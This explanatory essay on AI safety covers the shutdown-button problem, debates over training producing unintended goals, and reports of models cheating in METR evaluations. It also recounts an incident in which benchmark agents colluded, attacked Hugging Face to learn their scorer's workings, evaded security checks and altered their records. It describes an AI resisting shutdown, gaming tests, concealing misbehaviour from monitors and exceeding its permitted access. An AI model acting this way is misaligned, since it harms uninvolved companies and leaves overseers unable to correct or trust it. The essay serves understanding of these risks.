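Yudkowsky would still build defences as a fallback. He compares them to the containment shell of a nuclear plant, which engineers build without planning for the core to melt. The town would likewise keep the gate on its water tank. If the gate's log showed the AI repeatedly trying to flood the town, Arbital's advice would be to find out which assumption about the AI had failed, even though the gate had worked.

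Nobody knows how to apply the principle to a very capable AI. Suppose designers add a shutdown button to an AI whose goal is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch coffee once it is off, so it has a reason to resist being shut down.

- If they reward it for having a button, it still gains by keeping people from pressing the button.
- If they reward it for letting people press the button whenever they want to, it gains by changing what they want.
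- If they reward it for shutting down when somebody presses the button, it gains by first building another agent to fetch the coffee.

Designers might try to stop the AI from thinking about the button, but an accurate model of the world would include it. Arbital describes the general problem as unsolved.

### What training produces

The shutdown example assumes an AI that searches very widely for ways to achieve one fixed goal. In the discussion under *AI safety mindset*, a critic separated two worries that he thought Arbital had run together. One is that people may train a system to pursue X and regret it when they get X, as with Schmidhuber's compressor. The other is that the system they train may pursue something else. He thought it sensible to assume that a system built to maximise something might do so very well, but much more speculative to assume that any impressive training run might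 produce a malicious superintelligence.

The reply was that evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet people don't consciously pursue that aim and need training even to understand it. A capable system with the wrong goal might also pretend to have the right one, so developers could correct every difference they noticed and still not know what was left. Evolution shows that selection can produce unintended goals, but not how often training does so, or that those goals would set the system against its developers.

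Quintin Pope's simpler answer, in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, is to avoid rewarding AIs for bad actions. Training strengthens whatever tendencies led to the rewarded behaviour, so developers influence what a system searches for as well as how well it searches. Pope also considers computer security a misleading comparison because the training process, unlike a burglar studying a new lock, does not adapt to defeat a method that worked last time.

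One of Pope's readers asked what would happen if somebody did reward bad actions. Developers can do so by accident. Suppose a checker catches 95% of cheating, so cheating earns a reward 5% of the time. On a task that honest work solves 40% of the time, honest work earns rewards far more often than cheating does. On an impossible task, honest work never earns a reward, so training on that task can only reinforce cheating. Pope's advice is sound, but to follow it developers need to recognise the bad actions and know which tasks are impossible.

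Alex Turner, another AI researcher, advises against building an agent that searches for whatever plan its evaluator scores highest, because such an agent would seek out the evaluator's mistakes. But he doesn't think learned systems have to work this way. A mother who cares about her daughter, for example, doesn't look for whatever would most convince her that the girl is happy. Image classifiers support part of his case. Countless altered pictures would fool a classifier, but the classifier doesn't search for them, so the danger comes from an attacker who does.

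Other critics point out that security professionals usually want to see a working attack before they accept that a flaw matters, and that people tend to forget warnings that came to nothing. Demanding a working attack is a good rule for ordinary software, but a worse one where the first demonstration might be a disaster, although demonstrations can also come from systems too weak to do that much harm.

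### Keeping the search away from the safeguard

Unlike a bank, which can't choose its burglars, an AI developer builds the optimiser and sets its tasks. Some people therefore think AI safety should not be treated as a contest between attacker and defender. They want designers to identify and avoid creating situations in which a strong search could gain by defeating a safeguard.

Suppose the town rewards its AI for cutting the electricity bill. The gate raises the bill whenever it orders extra pumping, so the AI would gain if the level sensor read too high. The town could instead train the AI only to forecast how much water people will use, score the forecasts against the customers' meters, and let an ordinary program run the pump. A false level reading would then not raise the AI's score. The AI might still gain by tampering with the meters, so the designers would have to consider those too.

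This approach also depends on a list, but one of rewards and connections that the designers chose themselves, so it is easier to complete than a list of an attacker's ideas. It works best for narrow jobs. An agent that can use any method to finish a task will try to get past whatever blocks it, which may include a safeguard. How far current agents do this is an empirical question.

### Cheating in tests

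Developers and testers can often read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. This text is the most direct evidence of motive, though a model may leave things out. The *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, describes models cheating in METR's evaluations. METR concluded that the models knew users did not want them to cheat and did so anyway.

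A year later, the problem had made one of METR's main measurements unreliable. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup. Cheating meant exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods. METR was estimating the length of task the model could complete in half of its attempts, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider either figure robust.

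The model also concealed misbehaviour. The incidents that OpenAI reported to METR included attempts to tell another copy of the model to hide evidence of misalignment. METR cautions that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the published text, but says the review did not change its conclusions.

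### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent is given a flaw in a program and has to exploit it. The benchmark's creators estimate that the task is impossible for about 30% to 40% of the programs. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

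Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, investigated why the agents did this. Two of the three work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found the attack grew out of a shared effort to get passing scores on impossible tasks. The agents could already produce the right answers by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check the record of their work and disqualify them. They hoped Hugging Face's data would show how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI was not using such a check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

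Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. Many had several reasons. The investigators did not have time to check this classification carefully.

Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to e-mail the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering. The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it.

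What the agents tried to hide, and from whom, is also evidence about their motives. They frequently discussed how to avoid automatic security checks but very rarely wrote about hiding from people. At least a fifth showed interest in altering the records of their own actions, but in the cases the investigators saw, they were trying to fool the scorer.

Cotra, giving her own opinion in Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot. A reader suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator had become useful for that. This fits most of what the agents wrote, but it doesn't fully explain why some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chance of passing because the results might help others. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught agents to collaborate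 in certain cases, which may be part of the reason, but the investigators were not asked to look into it.

We can't infer from these figures how a typical agent behaves, because these agents were not a random sample. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000, the 1,200 that used the message board were at most 6% of the total, and the investigators chose which records to read largely by looking for that board. Agents do seem to have followed one another readily, since more than 90% of the 533 active on the board during the attack joined in.

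The investigation had other limits. Nobody outside OpenAI could question the research model behind about 95% of the activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say they noted any important removal. The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the records. In an online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one reader objected that this method would fail badly if the models really were conspiring.

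Similar behaviour has occurred elsewhere. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic had described agents escaping sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, including how training produced the motives behind them.

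### Three adversaries and their defences

When a person uses AI to attack a computer, the hostile aim comes from the person. A developer can train its model to refuse to help, but the attacker may have access to another model. The computer's owner therefore has to defend it as she would against any skilled attacker, by repairing flaws, verifying critical code and limiting what each program may do. The searches of Firefox and Linux leave little doubt that AI can find flaws for such an attacker.

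An AI that looks for loopholes while pursuing an assigned task is a different problem, because its developer can change the task. Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows this kind of adversary. Developers can remove the impossible tasks they recognise, and can reward an agent for reporting that it is stuck. In the earlier example, where cheating on an impossible task succeeded 5% of the time, an honest report that earned a tenth of full marks would score higher on average than cheating. If the report earned half marks, the agent would also score higher by giving up on tasks it could solve 40% of the time. Agents still need confinement, because developers will not find every bad incentive, and the Hugging Face agents harmed a company that had nothing to do with their test.

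An AI that opposed its overseers would keep resisting after they had fixed the task, because they would still want to change its aims. It might behave well whenever it suspected a test. Developers would need confinement and monitoring that did not depend on its honesty, and could not safely use copies of it as monitors. Neither METR nor Wijk and colleagues found such an AI, so it remains a forecast, but they did find some of what it would need, including concealment, cooperation between agents and awareness of being tested. An agent that pursues a score hard enough might also begin to treat its supervisors as an obstacle.

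METR found it partly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught it and would probably catch worse tendencies too. METR would be more worried if future models showed much less misconduct, since they might have learned to hide it. Suppose monitors catch 90 of one model's 100 incidents, then catch 9 incidents with the next model. The second model may have misbehaved 10 times, with monitors still catching 90% of incidents, or 100 times, with monitors catching only 9%. METR says that telling these cases apart takes deep access to a company's internal systems, which the usual pre-release tests do not provide.
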